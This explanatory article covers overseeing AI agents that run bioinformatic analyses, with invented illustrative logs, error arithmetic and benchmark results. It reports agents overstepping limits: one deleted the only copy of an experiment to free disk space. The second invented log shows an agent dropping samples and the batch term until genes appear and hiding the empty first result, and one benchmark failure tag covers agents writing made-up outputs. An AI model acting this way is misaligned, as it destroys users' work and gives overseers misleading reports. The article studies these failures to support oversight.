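# Overseeing AI agents that plan and run bioinformatic analyses

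## What an agent does when it runs a bioinformatic analysis

Bioinformatics is the analysis of biological data by computer, especially data from DNA and RNA sequencing machines. Much of the daily work is chaining programs together. One program cleans the machine's output, another finds where in the genome each fragment belongs, and others count fragments and run statistical tests. A biologist then interprets the results. Until a few years ago, a person with some programming training built that chain and watched it run. AI agents can now do both. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, choosing each action based on the results so far. Given a question in plain English and a folder of data, it can query databases, install and run software, read intermediate results, fix errors and write up a conclusion, sometimes working unsupervised for several hours.

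Someone still has to take responsibility for that conclusion. Overseeing an agent means deciding what to delegate, what the agent may access and change, which steps a person must approve, and how to check the results. Those decisions are hard to make well without knowing what the agent does during a run, which is easiest to see in an ordinary analysis.

### From raw reads to a list of genes

The chain of programs is usually called a pipeline. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026), a suite of ten test tasks for agents, uses the term for any workflow that turns raw biological data into analyzed outputs. It also distinguishes input data, which come from the experiment at hand, from reference data, the baseline that many experiments share, such as a reference genome or a list of known genes. Reference data are easier to forget because nobody in the laboratory produced them.

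Suppose a laboratory wants to know which genes change expression in response to a treatment. It has twelve human RNA samples, six from treated cells and six from untreated ones, which it sequenced in two batches some weeks apart. The first batch holds four treated and two untreated samples, and the second holds two treated and four untreated.

Cells make RNA copies of the genes they are using, so the amount of RNA from a gene is a rough measure of its activity. The sequencing machine reads that RNA (strictly, DNA copies of it) in short fragments known as reads, often 100 to 150 letters long, and there may be tens of millions of them per sample. Each letter comes with an estimate of the chance that it is wrong. Quality control uses those estimates to find poor samples and to trim bad ends off the reads, along with any leftovers of the synthetic DNA that the laboratory attaches during preparation.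 Alignment then looks for the place in the reference genome that each read matches best. Counting adds up the reads that fall within each gene. The product is a count matrix, with one row per gene and one column per sample: for the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins, about 240,000 numbers. (Had the samples been DNA and the question about mutations, variant calling would take the place of counting. A program would look for positions where the reads consistently differ from the reference.)

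The statistical test comes next. A common choice is DESeq2, a software package that fits a small model to every gene:

log₂(expected count) = baseline + batch effect + treatment effect

after a correction for how deeply the machine sequenced each sample. The treatment effect is the number of interest. The package asks how surprising it would be if the true value were zero, then corrects for having asked 20,000 times, since a 5 percent threshold would otherwise yield about 1,000 false hits even if the treatment did nothing.

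Leaving out the batch term changes the answer. Suppose a gene's measured expression is twice as high in the first batch for technical reasons, and the treatment has no effect on it. The treated samples then average (4 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 1.67 units and the untreated ones average (2 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 6 = 1.33. Without the batch term, the gene's expression appears to rise by 25 percent under treatment.

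In the last step, interpretation, someone looks up what the changed genes do and draws a conclusion, for example that the treatment triggers an inflammatory response. That conclusion depends on every earlier choice in the analysis. Fa and colleagues note that reasonable choices about normalization, batch correction and statistical assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions from the same data, so there is often no single correct output to compare a result with.

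### One run, turn by turn

A researcher gives the twelve samples to an agent and asks it to find the genes that the treatment changes. The agent's model only produces text. The software around it, called a harness, supplies the tools, files and permissions and runs the model in a loop. When the model's text contains a tool call, such as a database query or a shell command, the harness executes it and feeds the result back to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for the company's coding agent, describes the loop as three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. A run is one attempt at an analysis, from instruction to report, and its trajectory is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results.

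The agent usually begins by restating the question as a task for software, such as testing each gene for a difference between treated and untreated samples and keeping those that pass a 5 percent false discovery rate. In doing so, it has already made a decision, because the person didn't specify a threshold. It then drafts a plan and starts on it.

```
ILLUSTRATIVE LOG (invented and shortened)

turn 1    call     open samples.csv; list the read files
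          result   12 samples; columns: name, treatment, batch; 24 files
          next     fetch reference data

turn 3    call     query Ensembl for human genome and gene annotation
          result   GRCh38 sequence and matching annotation saved
          next     align with STAR, using the index on this machine

turn 8    call     align sample 01
          result   ERROR: index incompatible with this version of STAR
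          next     rebuild the index and retry

turn 9    call     rebuild index; align all samples
          result   12 of 12 finished
          next     count reads per gene

turn 14   call     plot samples by overall similarity
          result   two clusters, matching batch 1 and batch 2
          next     add batch to the statistical model
```

Ensembl is a public genome database, GRCh38 is a version of the human reference genome, and STAR is an alignment program. In turn 8 the software stopped, so the agent had to do something else. In turn 14 nothing had failed, but the agent read a plot, one of the run's artifacts (the files that a run produces), and changed the model in response. If it had skipped the plot, the run would still have finished and produced a table of genes, some of them listed only because of the batch. An error that leaves a plausible result and raises no error message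 is a silent failure. Every later turn builds on that table, so the error would have affected those turns too.

After turn 14 the agent fits the model, looks up the changed genes in pathway databases, perhaps draws figures, and writes the report. By then it has also chosen a trimming threshold, a rule for dropping genes with very low counts, and a version of every program, and it may leave all of these choices out of the report.

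Real runs follow the same pattern. *Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the biomedical agent of that name, tested the agent on eight kinds of task and reports averages of between 6 and 24 steps, depending on the kind. In one case study, a scientist asked the agent to work out which genes control others in the developing human skeleton, using data from 336,162 cell nuclei. The agent completed ten stages in just over five hours. When it hit problems such as mismatched variable names, it debugged its code on a small sample of the data and then continued. It kept its code, figures and logs in an organized folder throughout.

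Another of their case studies shows how an agent can report an implausible result. A researcher gave the agent 458 spreadsheets from 30 people who had worn glucose and temperature sensors, and asked it to find meaningful patterns in body heat. The agent inferred mealtimes from spikes in glucose and reported that temperature rose after eating by an average of 2.19 °C, with a median of 1.10 °C and values for individual participants of up to 15.56 °C. The preprint interprets the variation between participants as a sign of different metabolic types, but a person's body does not warm by 15 °C after a meal. A sensor that came loose and was reattached seems a likelier cause, and a few such readings would also help explain why the average is twice the median. Nothing prompted the agent to question the figure, as a physiologist probably would have.

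### Scripts, copilots, workflow managers and agents

Several older ways of using software for the same analysis superficially resemble an agent. A single-shot model gives one answer to one prompt and runs nothing itself. If asked about the twelve samples, it writes a script for the analyst to run. A copilot gives advice throughout a conversation, but the analyst stays in charge of the design. A workflow manager, such as Nextflow, Snakemake or Galaxy, contains no language model. It executes a graph of steps that a developer specified in advance, where each arrow points from a step to one that needs its output.

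*Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026), a perspective article in *Cell Genomics*, distinguishes agents from chatbots by who acts. When a chatbot writes a script, the human runs it and judges the output, whereas an agent runs the code itself and decides what to do next. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (Pham and Hy, 2026), a review of 109 systems, compares copilots, workflow engines and agents by planning, execution, traceability and typical failure. The table below draws on both papers and adds the single-shot case and the batch problem from turn 14.

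| | Single-shot model | Copilot | Workflow manager | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the steps | The model, once, before any results exist | The analyst, with suggestions | A developer, in advance | The model, again after each result |
| Who runs them | The analyst | Mostly the analyst | The workflow manager | The agent, through its harness |
| When the samples cluster by batch | The script runs the formula it already contains | The analyst may notice and ask for advice | The plot goes into the output folder and the fixed formula runs | The agent can change the formula, if it looks |
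| Record left behind | The script | Usually little | Detailed logs of every step | The trajectory, if the harness saves it |
| Typical failure | Code that does not fit the data | Plausible advice without support | Correct execution of the wrong analysis | A poor plan, or too little checking |

One system can fill several of these roles. An agent may launch a complete Nextflow pipeline as a single tool call, wait while it processes the twelve samples from reads to counts, and only then start making choices. Corpas et al. and Pham and Hy both describe this arrangement. Its advantage is that the fixed part follows the same steps every time.

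An agent may not produce the same results when it repeats an analysis. Fa and colleagues gave the same tasks to one agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the Codex harness, four times each (one slow task ran only once). They compared the final lists, of genes or pathways for example, by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.43, where 1 means the lists are identical. They suspect that the agent inferred different parameters and made different intermediate decisions from run to run, and that some randomness in the tools also contributed. The model dates from late 2025 and newer ones may be more consistent, but an analyst should not expect an agent to repeat its results as reliably as a workflow manager does.

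### The perturbation test

Vendors use the word "agent" freely, so a product's name is a poor guide to which column of the table it belongs in. Corpas and colleagues propose a test that keeps the input the same but alters an intermediate result, for example by having a tool return an unexpected error or an anomalous value. Under this test, a system that does not change its course in response is not an agent. In their illustrative analysis of DNA from a child and both parents, the alignment program rejects its index, and the agent rebuilds the index and resumes, much as in turn 8 above.

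Corpas and colleagues intend their test to separate decisions made during the run from branches written beforehand, but it can do so only if no developer planned for the perturbation. For example, if a developer has written a rule into a Nextflow pipeline that resubmits a failed step with more memory, that pipeline would also change course when a step ran out of memory.

Their worked example falls short of this. It uses ClawBio, an open library of bioinformatics routines for agents, which Corpas created and maintains. An early audit had found that one ClawBio routine, when given an empty genetic file, returned "all-normal" results and recommended doses for 51 drugs. In June 2026 Corpas and colleagues reran the repaired routine on an empty file, a file with the wrong content and a file with only comments. It halted with an explicit error each time, and it produced a complete report from a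 valid file. The repair is clearly worthwhile. But they altered the input instead of an intermediate result, and a well-written fixed program also halts on bad input, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether an agent would replan.

Better evidence comes from Fa and colleagues, who planted corrupted input files in their ten tasks and read the logs to see what the agent did. It recognized the corruption in seven. In a separate condition, they added irrelevant decoy files, and the agent used them in two of the ten tasks. So an agent that generally responds to surprises can still miss a particular one.

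An overseer can run a version of the perturbation test on a copy of the data. In the RNA example, the overseer would let the agent produce the count matrix, replace one sample's column with zeros, and let the agent continue. The agent might stop and report the problem, drop the sample and say so in its report, drop the sample without saying so, or carry on with all twelve samples. Dropping the sample passes the test whether or not the agent reports it, because the agent changed course, but an overseer would want to know if it was reported.

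Corpas and colleagues' full definition requires an agent to decide at runtime, refine its work based on intermediate results, take instructions in natural language, and operate within a structured library of validated operations, which they call skills. A skill packages code, settings, data references and tests under a version number, with a plain-language description that lets the agent find it. General coding agents don't meet the library condition by default because they write new code for each problem, although Anthropic lets users add skills to Claude Code. Pham and Hy require only a revisable plan with several steps, tool use that keeps track of the state of the work, and an inspectable record of evidence or execution.

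The broader definition is more useful for oversight because it includes coding agents that improvise scripts. Such an agent working on patient data needs at least as much watching as one confined to tested routines.

### What laboratories use in 2026

Biomni, from Stanford University, is the best-known system built for biology. The peer-reviewed article appeared in *Science* in July 2026. Its developers first had a language model read the 100 most recent papers in each of 25 subject areas on bioRxiv, the preprint server for biology, and extract the tasks, tools and databases that the research had needed. Human experts then checked the tools. The resulting environment had 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, according to both the preprint and Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026), the announcement of the *Science* article. Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent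 set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries* instead reports 82 tools, 108 packages and 68 databases, which it took from the Biomni website at launch.

Biomni selects the tools that seem relevant to a request, drafts a plan, then writes and runs code for each step, revising the plan as results come in. It has one function for each large online database, which takes a question in plain language and uses a second call to a language model to turn it into a formal query. This is convenient, but it adds another point at which the query may differ from the question the user meant to ask. *A Research Agent for All Biology*, a summary of the system, reports that a separate copy of the model evaluates every intermediate output and can make the agent repeat a step.

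Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026) describes how a scientist can also review the plan, follow the steps and intervene at any time. It reports that more than 15,000 scientists ran 100,000 workflows in Biomni in the tool's first nine months. Stanford University says over 10,000 laboratories have used the prototype. These figures come from the institution that built Biomni, and they don't show how many users read the plan. A startup, Phylo, now owns the hosted version, while the code remains open.

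Many analysts open a general coding agent in the folder with their data instead of using a product built for biology. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven such systems, calls Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the two dominant commercial ones. Claude Code can run any command that its user could type in a terminal, so it can use nearly all bioinformatics software. Fa and colleagues had both agents run whole pipelines with only a simple system prompt. The strongest models usually produced the requested final file, though its contents were not necessarily correct. General agents also compare well with specialized ones. According to the Scripps AI Enablement catalogue, the best published configuration on BiomniBench, a benchmark that draws its categories from queries to Biomni, ran on Claude Code.

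The remaining group ties the model to curated procedures. CellAtria, from the drug company AstraZeneca, can start from a published paper, fetch the dataset behind it and run the data through one standardized pipeline for single-cell RNA. Corpas and colleagues describe this as a deliberate choice of reproducibility over flexibility. Bioinfoysis allows more flexibility. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a planner that keeps a checklist and may revise pending steps after each result but cannot rewrite completed ones. For an analysis like the RNA example, a differential-expression skill guides the agent from inspecting the count matrix and matching the samples to fitting the model and testing. If a column is missing or the samples do not match, the harness returns the failure for a limited number of retries. It also checks that the files an agent reports exist before it accepts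 a step.

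## How acting on its own results changes an AI system's errors

A single-shot model can make any mistake that an agent can. If an analyst asks it for a script to analyze the twelve RNA samples, it may misname a column, pick a poor threshold or leave out the batch term. But the analyst runs the script, so a person is there when something goes wrong. An agent acts on its own results, which affects how far a mistake spreads, what else it damages and how hard it is to find afterwards.

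Suppose the agent swaps the treatment labels of two samples while reading the sample sheet. Alignment and counting still work, because neither uses the labels. The statistical test then compares the wrong groups, the pathway search looks up the wrong genes, and the written conclusion agrees with both. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), an analysis of where agents break down, calls this history error accumulation. A missing filter or a wrong identifier gets into an intermediate table, later steps reuse the table as if it were correct, and the output is internally consistent but wrong. Agents often make this worse by patching the current step when they should recheck an earlier assumption. A fixed script also passes errors to later steps, but an agent uses the faulty results to choose what those steps will be.

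The agent also makes analytical choices during the run that people may never see. With a script, an analyst can read the threshold and object to it before anything runs. An agent chooses how to respond to a surprising result partway through the run, and its report may describe only the final version of the analysis.

An agent's tool calls also have effects outside the conversation. They can delete files, submit jobs to a shared computing cluster and query other people's servers, whereas a script in a chat window does nothing until someone runs it. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, terminal use and bioinformatics. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running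 experiment, and the run still counted as solved. An audit flagged only 65 unsafe actions in the whole collection, but three quarters of them were irreversible.

A reviewer has a long trajectory to check instead of one answer, and reading all of it could use up the time the agent saved. The end of the run is a poor place to start, because Rahman and colleagues found that 84 percent of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that was correct on its own. Errors tend to start much earlier. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the step where the error entered. In the 88 runs where they could measure it, the median was 18 percent of the way through. A language model labeled these steps, and the study doesn't report how often human annotators would agree with it, though its label fell within one step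 of an existing human label in 59 percent of those runs.

### The arithmetic of a 20-step run

Small error rates add up quickly over a run. Suppose an analysis takes 20 steps, each step is correct 95 percent of the time, and the steps are independent of one another. The chance that all 20 are correct is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so about 36 percent of runs are free of error. At 98 percent per step, the figure is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent. Now go back to 95 percent and add checks that catch and repair 80 percent of the errors as they happen. The error rate per step falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and 0.99²⁰ gives 82 percent. On these assumptions, checks that miss a fifth of all errors do more for the run than a model that makes 60 percent fewer of them.

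Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how many steps a run can take before the chance of an error-free result falls to some level s. With accuracy p per step, the answer is roughly ln(s) / ln(p). For a 50 percent chance of no errors, the limit is about 14 steps at 95 percent accuracy, 34 at 98 percent and 69 at 99 percent. A gain in accuracy that looks trivial on a single question can therefore double the length of task a model can complete. They are clear that this is an illustration. It assumes constant accuracy, independent steps and no self-correction, and real runs break all three assumptions.

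An agent's errors share causes. If it misreads the batch column, it will get the plot, the formula and the interpretation wrong, so one misreading produces three wrong steps. In Rahman and colleagues' data on software runs, a step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. At those two rates, about 4.8 percent of steps would be wrong overall. If errors were independent, 37 percent of 20-step runs would contain none, but because they cluster, 53 percent would. The same number of errors therefore falls on fewer runs, about two per affected run instead of one and a half, so an overseer who finds one error has good reason to look for another.

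Checks can also miss more errors when whatever misled the agent misleads the checker too. The 82 percent figure assumes that a check catches 80 percent of errors at every step, whatever their cause. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs. Their paper is about systems of several agents, but the same concern applies when a second copy of a model reviews the first copy's output, as in Biomni. If the agent misreads an ambiguous column header, the reviewing copy will probably misread it too.

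The formula is too pessimistic in another respect, because it treats every error as fatal. Some errors, such as a mislabeled axis on an unused figure, do no harm, and agents repair others. In Rahman and colleagues' study, 30.5 percent of the runs in which annotators found a mistake still solved the task. If that rate applied to the 20-step run at 95 percent accuracy, the success rate would be about 55 percent instead of 36 percent.

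How much repair matters depends on how long the damage stays reversible. Wang and colleagues give a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of failing. Without repair, only about 10 percent of runs avoid failure over 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25 percent chance of being repaired at each step, about 60 percent avoid failure. The rates are invented, but the model shows why a moderately good chance of noticing and repairing contamination at each step can keep a long run from failing.

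### When an agent's own mistakes are in its context

A language model's context is the text it receives as input, which in an agent includes its own earlier messages. It seems plausible that a context full of mistakes would lead to more of them. The jumps from 3.0 to 40.4 percent in the software runs and from 5.3 to 58.1 percent in the terminal runs fit this idea. (The bioinformatics runs are excluded because the annotators marked only their first mistakes.) However, these figures are observational, and hard tasks produce wrong steps both early and late, so some of the jump would appear even if no mistake influenced another.

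An experiment can separate the two explanations by introducing mistakes deliberately. Sinha and colleagues designed a simple task that requires no planning and no knowledge from training. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of a set of five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest of the models in the main comparison were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its attempts.

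Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's previous answers in the conversation history with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were close to perfect at turn 100, so length alone did not much reduce their accuracy. As the share of inserted errors rose, their accuracy at turn 100 fell. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it affected larger models too. One explanation they offer is that training rewards a model for producing the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

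Thinking models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, behaved differently. The Qwen3 models with thinking turned on kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This is only partly reassuring for agents built on such models, because the experiment counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. It therefore tests whether old mistakes cause new ones, but gives little evidence about whether the model fixes the old ones. For example, an agent working with swapped treatment labels could carry out every later step correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

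*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested whether a model recovers from a single wrong value. The model processed a ledger one record at a time and wrote a running count of the records with each answer. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Around step 100, Serval replaced the count in the model's last answer with one that was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false count and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Putting a block of irrelevant text before each record also caused counting errors in 20 of 20 runs, which is a concern for agents because their contexts fill up with installation logs. However, these results are all from one small model, Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, and the reminders came from a source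 that already had the correct count.

Evidence from newer and more realistic settings is thinner. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Wilson Lee of repeated runs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. With the model and task held fixed, a departure from the usual sequence of tool calls was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point higher chance that the next call would also depart from it. Task difficulty is therefore largely ruled out as the explanation, although a departure isn't always an error. Some self-influence seems likely to remain in agents, but its strength in the best current models is uncertain because the planted-error experiments used models from 2025 or earlier.

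Telling a model to recheck its work didn't reliably help in Sinha and colleagues' task. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the rechecking used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck. Removing older turns from the context worked better. The nearest equivalent in an analysis is to start a new session from files that someone has verified, which discards the old mistakes along with any useful notes that were never saved.

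### What the loop repairs

The same loop that spreads errors also lets an agent fix them. In the RNA example, the alignment program rejected its index in turn 8. A single-shot model's script would have stopped there until the analyst intervened, but the agent rebuilt the index and carried on. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) classified successful runs on 36 terminal tasks. In 39 to 44 percent of these runs, depending on how the agent had been trained, the agent hit an error, diagnosed it and repaired it. In the rest, it avoided the problem in advance.

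How well agents repair their mistakes depends heavily on whether the environment signals an error. Software agents in Rahman and colleagues' data overlooked their own mistakes in 76 percent of cases but still solved the task 72 percent of the time, because failing tests or error messages exposed the mistakes they had missed. Terminal agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong but solved only 19 percent of tasks, because they had no comparable feedback to confirm a fix. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated survival world, found a similar pattern. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error, but struggled without an error signal.

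This is a problem for bioinformatics, where a wrong sample label or an unsuitable reference produces a clean table and no error message. In 72 percent of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the run ended, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. When a problem was flagged, the typical response changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, and no response fully removed the faulty belief or plan. The study covered only failed runs, so these figures leave out successful recoveries, and agents in general do better than this.

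An overseer can ask for checks that expose silent failures. If the RNA samples came from both men and women, the agent could compare each sample's expression of Y-chromosome genes with the recorded sex, which would expose many label swaps. It could repeat the statistical test twelve times, leaving out a different sample each time, to see whether one sample drives the result. It could also run a second statistical package and investigate the genes on which the two disagree. A hurried analyst might skip these checks, but an agent can run them all in one afternoon. It can then act on the results, which a system that gives only a single answer cannot do.

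### Technical repairs and scientific changes

Some fixes that let a run continue also change the analysis. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*, a review article by Ang, Lipovich and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a retry that corrects a malformed command, a missing dependency or a file path from one that changes a quality threshold, the genome build (the version of the reference genome) or the statistical contrast (which groups the test compares). Correcting a command lets the planned analysis run, whereas changing the contrast makes it a different analysis, but both appear in the log as a failed attempt followed by a successful one.

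| Problem | Technical repair | Scientific change |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment program rejects its index | Rebuild the index from the same genome sequence | Download a ready-made index for an older genome build |
| Sample names differ between two files | Strip a file suffix so that all twelve match | Drop the samples that fail to match |
| A package will not install | Install the same version from another source | Switch to a package with a different statistical test |
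| A program runs out of memory | Request more memory | Analyze a random subset of the reads |
| The table of changed genes is empty | Correct a wrong column name | Relax the threshold, remove samples or change the contrast |

The last row is the most dangerous, because an empty table looks like a malfunction. The researcher asked for the genes that the treatment changes, and the agent has none to report. Suppose the RNA run from earlier continues like this:

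```
ILLUSTRATIVE LOG (invented and shortened)

turn 15   call     test treatment effect, with batch in the model
          result   0 genes pass the 5 percent threshold
          next     look for problem samples

turn 16   call     reopen the similarity plot
          result   4 samples sit with the opposite treatment group
          next     remove them as outliers

turn 17   call     repeat the test on 8 samples
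          result   ERROR: cannot separate batch from treatment
          next     remove batch from the model

turn 18   call     repeat the test
          result   1,412 genes pass the 5 percent threshold
          next     write the report
```

The four samples look like outliers only because the plot groups samples by batch, as the agent had noted in turn 14. Each batch holds four samples from one treatment group and two from the other, so those two appear to sit with the wrong group. Removing all four leaves treated samples only from the first batch and untreated samples only from the second, so no statistical model can separate the effect of treatment from that of batch. This caused the error in turn 17, which the agent handles much as it handled the rejected index in turn 8, by changing whatever triggered the error message. The gene from the earlier example, which seemed to rise by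 25 percent when the model left out the batch term, now appears to double.

If the agent saves only its last attempt, the evidence of the earlier ones is lost. The final script reads eight samples, fits one formula and finishes without an error, and anyone who reruns it will get the same 1,412 genes. The report might mention that the agent removed four outliers, but that sounds like routine care, and a reader couldn't tell that the planned analysis had found nothing. Ang and colleagues argue more generally that a record of only the successful run can hide the alternatives that led to it, but they don't measure how often this happens with agents.

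Repeating an analysis raises the chance of a false positive, even when each attempt is defensible. If a treatment does nothing, one test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, and four independent tests have a 19 percent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). Retries on the same data aren't independent, so the chance is usually lower than 19 percent, but a reader who sees only one attempt will assume it is 5 percent.

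The two kinds of fix aren't always easy to tell apart in advance. For example, installing a newer version of the same package can change a default setting, even though it looks like a technical fix. One way to check is to rerun a step that had already worked. If the fix was only technical, the output should match the old output, apart from small numerical differences.

An agent that gets an empty table should look for a technical fault, since gene identifiers in the wrong format or an overly strict filter could leave nothing to test. If it finds no fault, it should report zero genes at the planned threshold as the result.

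## Deciding which analyses to delegate

An agent's reliability depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has scored from 12 to 81 percent on published bioinformatics tests. A laboratory that wants to delegate an analysis, such as that of the twelve RNA samples, therefore has to find the test most like its own task and allow for what that test leaves out.

### Whole studies from raw data

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a long unsupervised run. It gave agents the raw data and research objective from each of 20 published biology studies, along with guidance that named the tools, parameters, comparisons and filters to use. The agents had to rebuild each analysis and produce the same artifacts as the original researchers, such as count matrices, tables of changed genes and lists of affected pathways. There are 138 artifacts in total, between four and 14 per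 study. A run could last up to 24 hours on a machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory, and a gateway blocked the original papers and their processed data.

A program compares each artifact with the published one and multiplies together up to four measures of agreement. For a count matrix, these are how well the gene names match, how well the sample names match, and how closely the numbers agree. A matrix with values of 0.92, 1.00 and 0.86 scores 0.79, just below the pass mark of 0.80. To set that mark, Koch and colleagues asked domain experts to rate 25 artifacts from 1 to 5, where 4 or more meant that any differences left the main interpretation intact. The mark is the average score of the artifacts rated at least 4, so it will probably fail some that an expert would accept. All 25 artifacts came from one model, GLM 5.2, so the mark may suit other models' mistakes less well.

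Thirteen models attempted each study once. Each model's score is the share of a study's artifacts that passed, averaged over the 20 studies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 0.48, followed by Kimi K3 at 0.47 and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.46, and the weakest model scored zero. A score of 0.48 does not mean that the agent fully reproduced about half of the studies. The median study has five artifacts, and if each passed independently with a probability of 0.48, all five would pass only 2.5 percent of the time (0.48⁵). The true figure is higher because artifacts from the same study tend to pass or fail together, but a user should still expect something in the output to be wrong.

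An average run took 6.8 hours and 695 model turns and cost $43, and the most expensive run cost $525. Price did not predict quality well. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview cost $129 per study and scored 0.25, while Kimi K3 cost $15.

Agents did much worse with large files, averaging 0.10 across models on studies with more than 100 GB of raw data and 0.36 on the rest. Judging by these averages, only about three of the 20 studies were that large, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some drop is plausible, since a failed alignment of 200 GB leaves little of the 24 hours for another attempt.

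Koch and colleagues also sorted the artifacts by how many analysis steps separate them from the raw data. The average pass rate was 0.30 at one step, 0.44 at two and 0.24 at three or more. In their abstract, they combine the first two groups into 0.36 and report a decline with depth, but compounding errors alone cannot explain the rise from 0.30 to 0.44. The most likely explanation is that some kinds of artifact are easier to match than others. A count matrix has to agree on thousands of genes and on the scale of the numbers, so an agent that used a slightly different gene annotation could fail there and still find mostly the same changed genes.

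Newer models have improved on these results only a little. As of mid-October, Gemini 4 Argon leads Edison Scientific's public leaderboard, *BixBench3* (2026), with 0.52, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.51, Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.50 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.49. These gaps are too small to be strong evidence of which model is better. If scores vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 20 studies has a standard error of about 0.07. Costs have changed more than scores. GPT-6 Sol scores 0.47 at $13 per study, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.48 at $34.

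### How the BixBench3 runs failed

A language model, GPT-5.5, read a condensed record of each run and labeled the run's faults using a fixed list of ten labels. The right-hand column shows how each label applies to the RNA example.

| Failure tag | What the agent did | In the RNA analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Environment setup failure | Never got the required software or reference files to work | STAR does not install, so alignment cannot start |
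| Input misinterpretation | Misread the data | It swaps the labels of two samples |
| Wrong method substitution | Used a different method from the prescribed one | It runs a t-test on each gene instead of DESeq2 |
| Method misconfigured | Used the right method with the wrong settings | It leaves batch out of the formula |
| Incomplete data | Analyzed only part of the data | It tests eight of the twelve samples |
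| Output format violation | Wrote the wrong file name, columns or units | It renames the gene column |
| Synthetic or placeholder output | Wrote invented or empty values | It makes up counts for a sample that failed |
| Premature termination | Stopped before writing every file | It delivers the count matrix but no gene table |
| Inefficient analysis | Wasted the available time | It aligns one sample at a time on 32 cores |
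| Repetitive retry loop | Repeated a failing command without a diagnosis | It resubmits the rejected index ten times |

Retry loops were 2.2 times as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs, and premature termination was 2.0 times as common. Of the 65 highest-scoring runs, one stopped early and none got stuck in a loop. Setup failures, incomplete data and synthetic outputs were also more common among the lowest-scoring runs. Misconfigured methods were less common, probably because a run has to get fairly far before it can misconfigure a method.

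Models with more tags had lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.92. However, the judging model was given the grading results before it checked the runs for faults, which may have strengthened the correlation.

For an overseer, the tagged errors differ mainly in how easy they are to notice. A missing file or a command that fails for hours is easy to spot, but a wrong setting usually fails silently. If better agents mostly eliminate the loops and early stops, a larger share of their remaining errors will be silent, so someone still needs to check the settings even when an agent always finishes.

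### Short problems with one right answer

Agents do far better when the problem is small and its answer is easy to verify. The 2026 preprint *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* introduced CompBioBench, a set of 100 problems from the drug company Genentech. Its builders generate data or alter real datasets so that they know the answer. For example, they might swap two sample labels and ask which two were swapped, a question with one correct answer whatever method the agent uses. The agent starts with almost nothing installed and has to fetch the software and data it needs.

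OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 solved 83 percent of the problems, Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 82 percent, and Claude Code solved 81 percent with Opus 4.6 and 78 percent with Opus 4.7. On the hardest questions, scores ranged from 49 percent for Gemini to 69 percent for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Koch and colleagues report an average time of 11 to 18 minutes per problem. Readers should treat later scores with some caution because people have posted worked solutions online. Genentech's *CompBioBench v1 Leaderboard* warns entrants to keep their agents away from these solutions.

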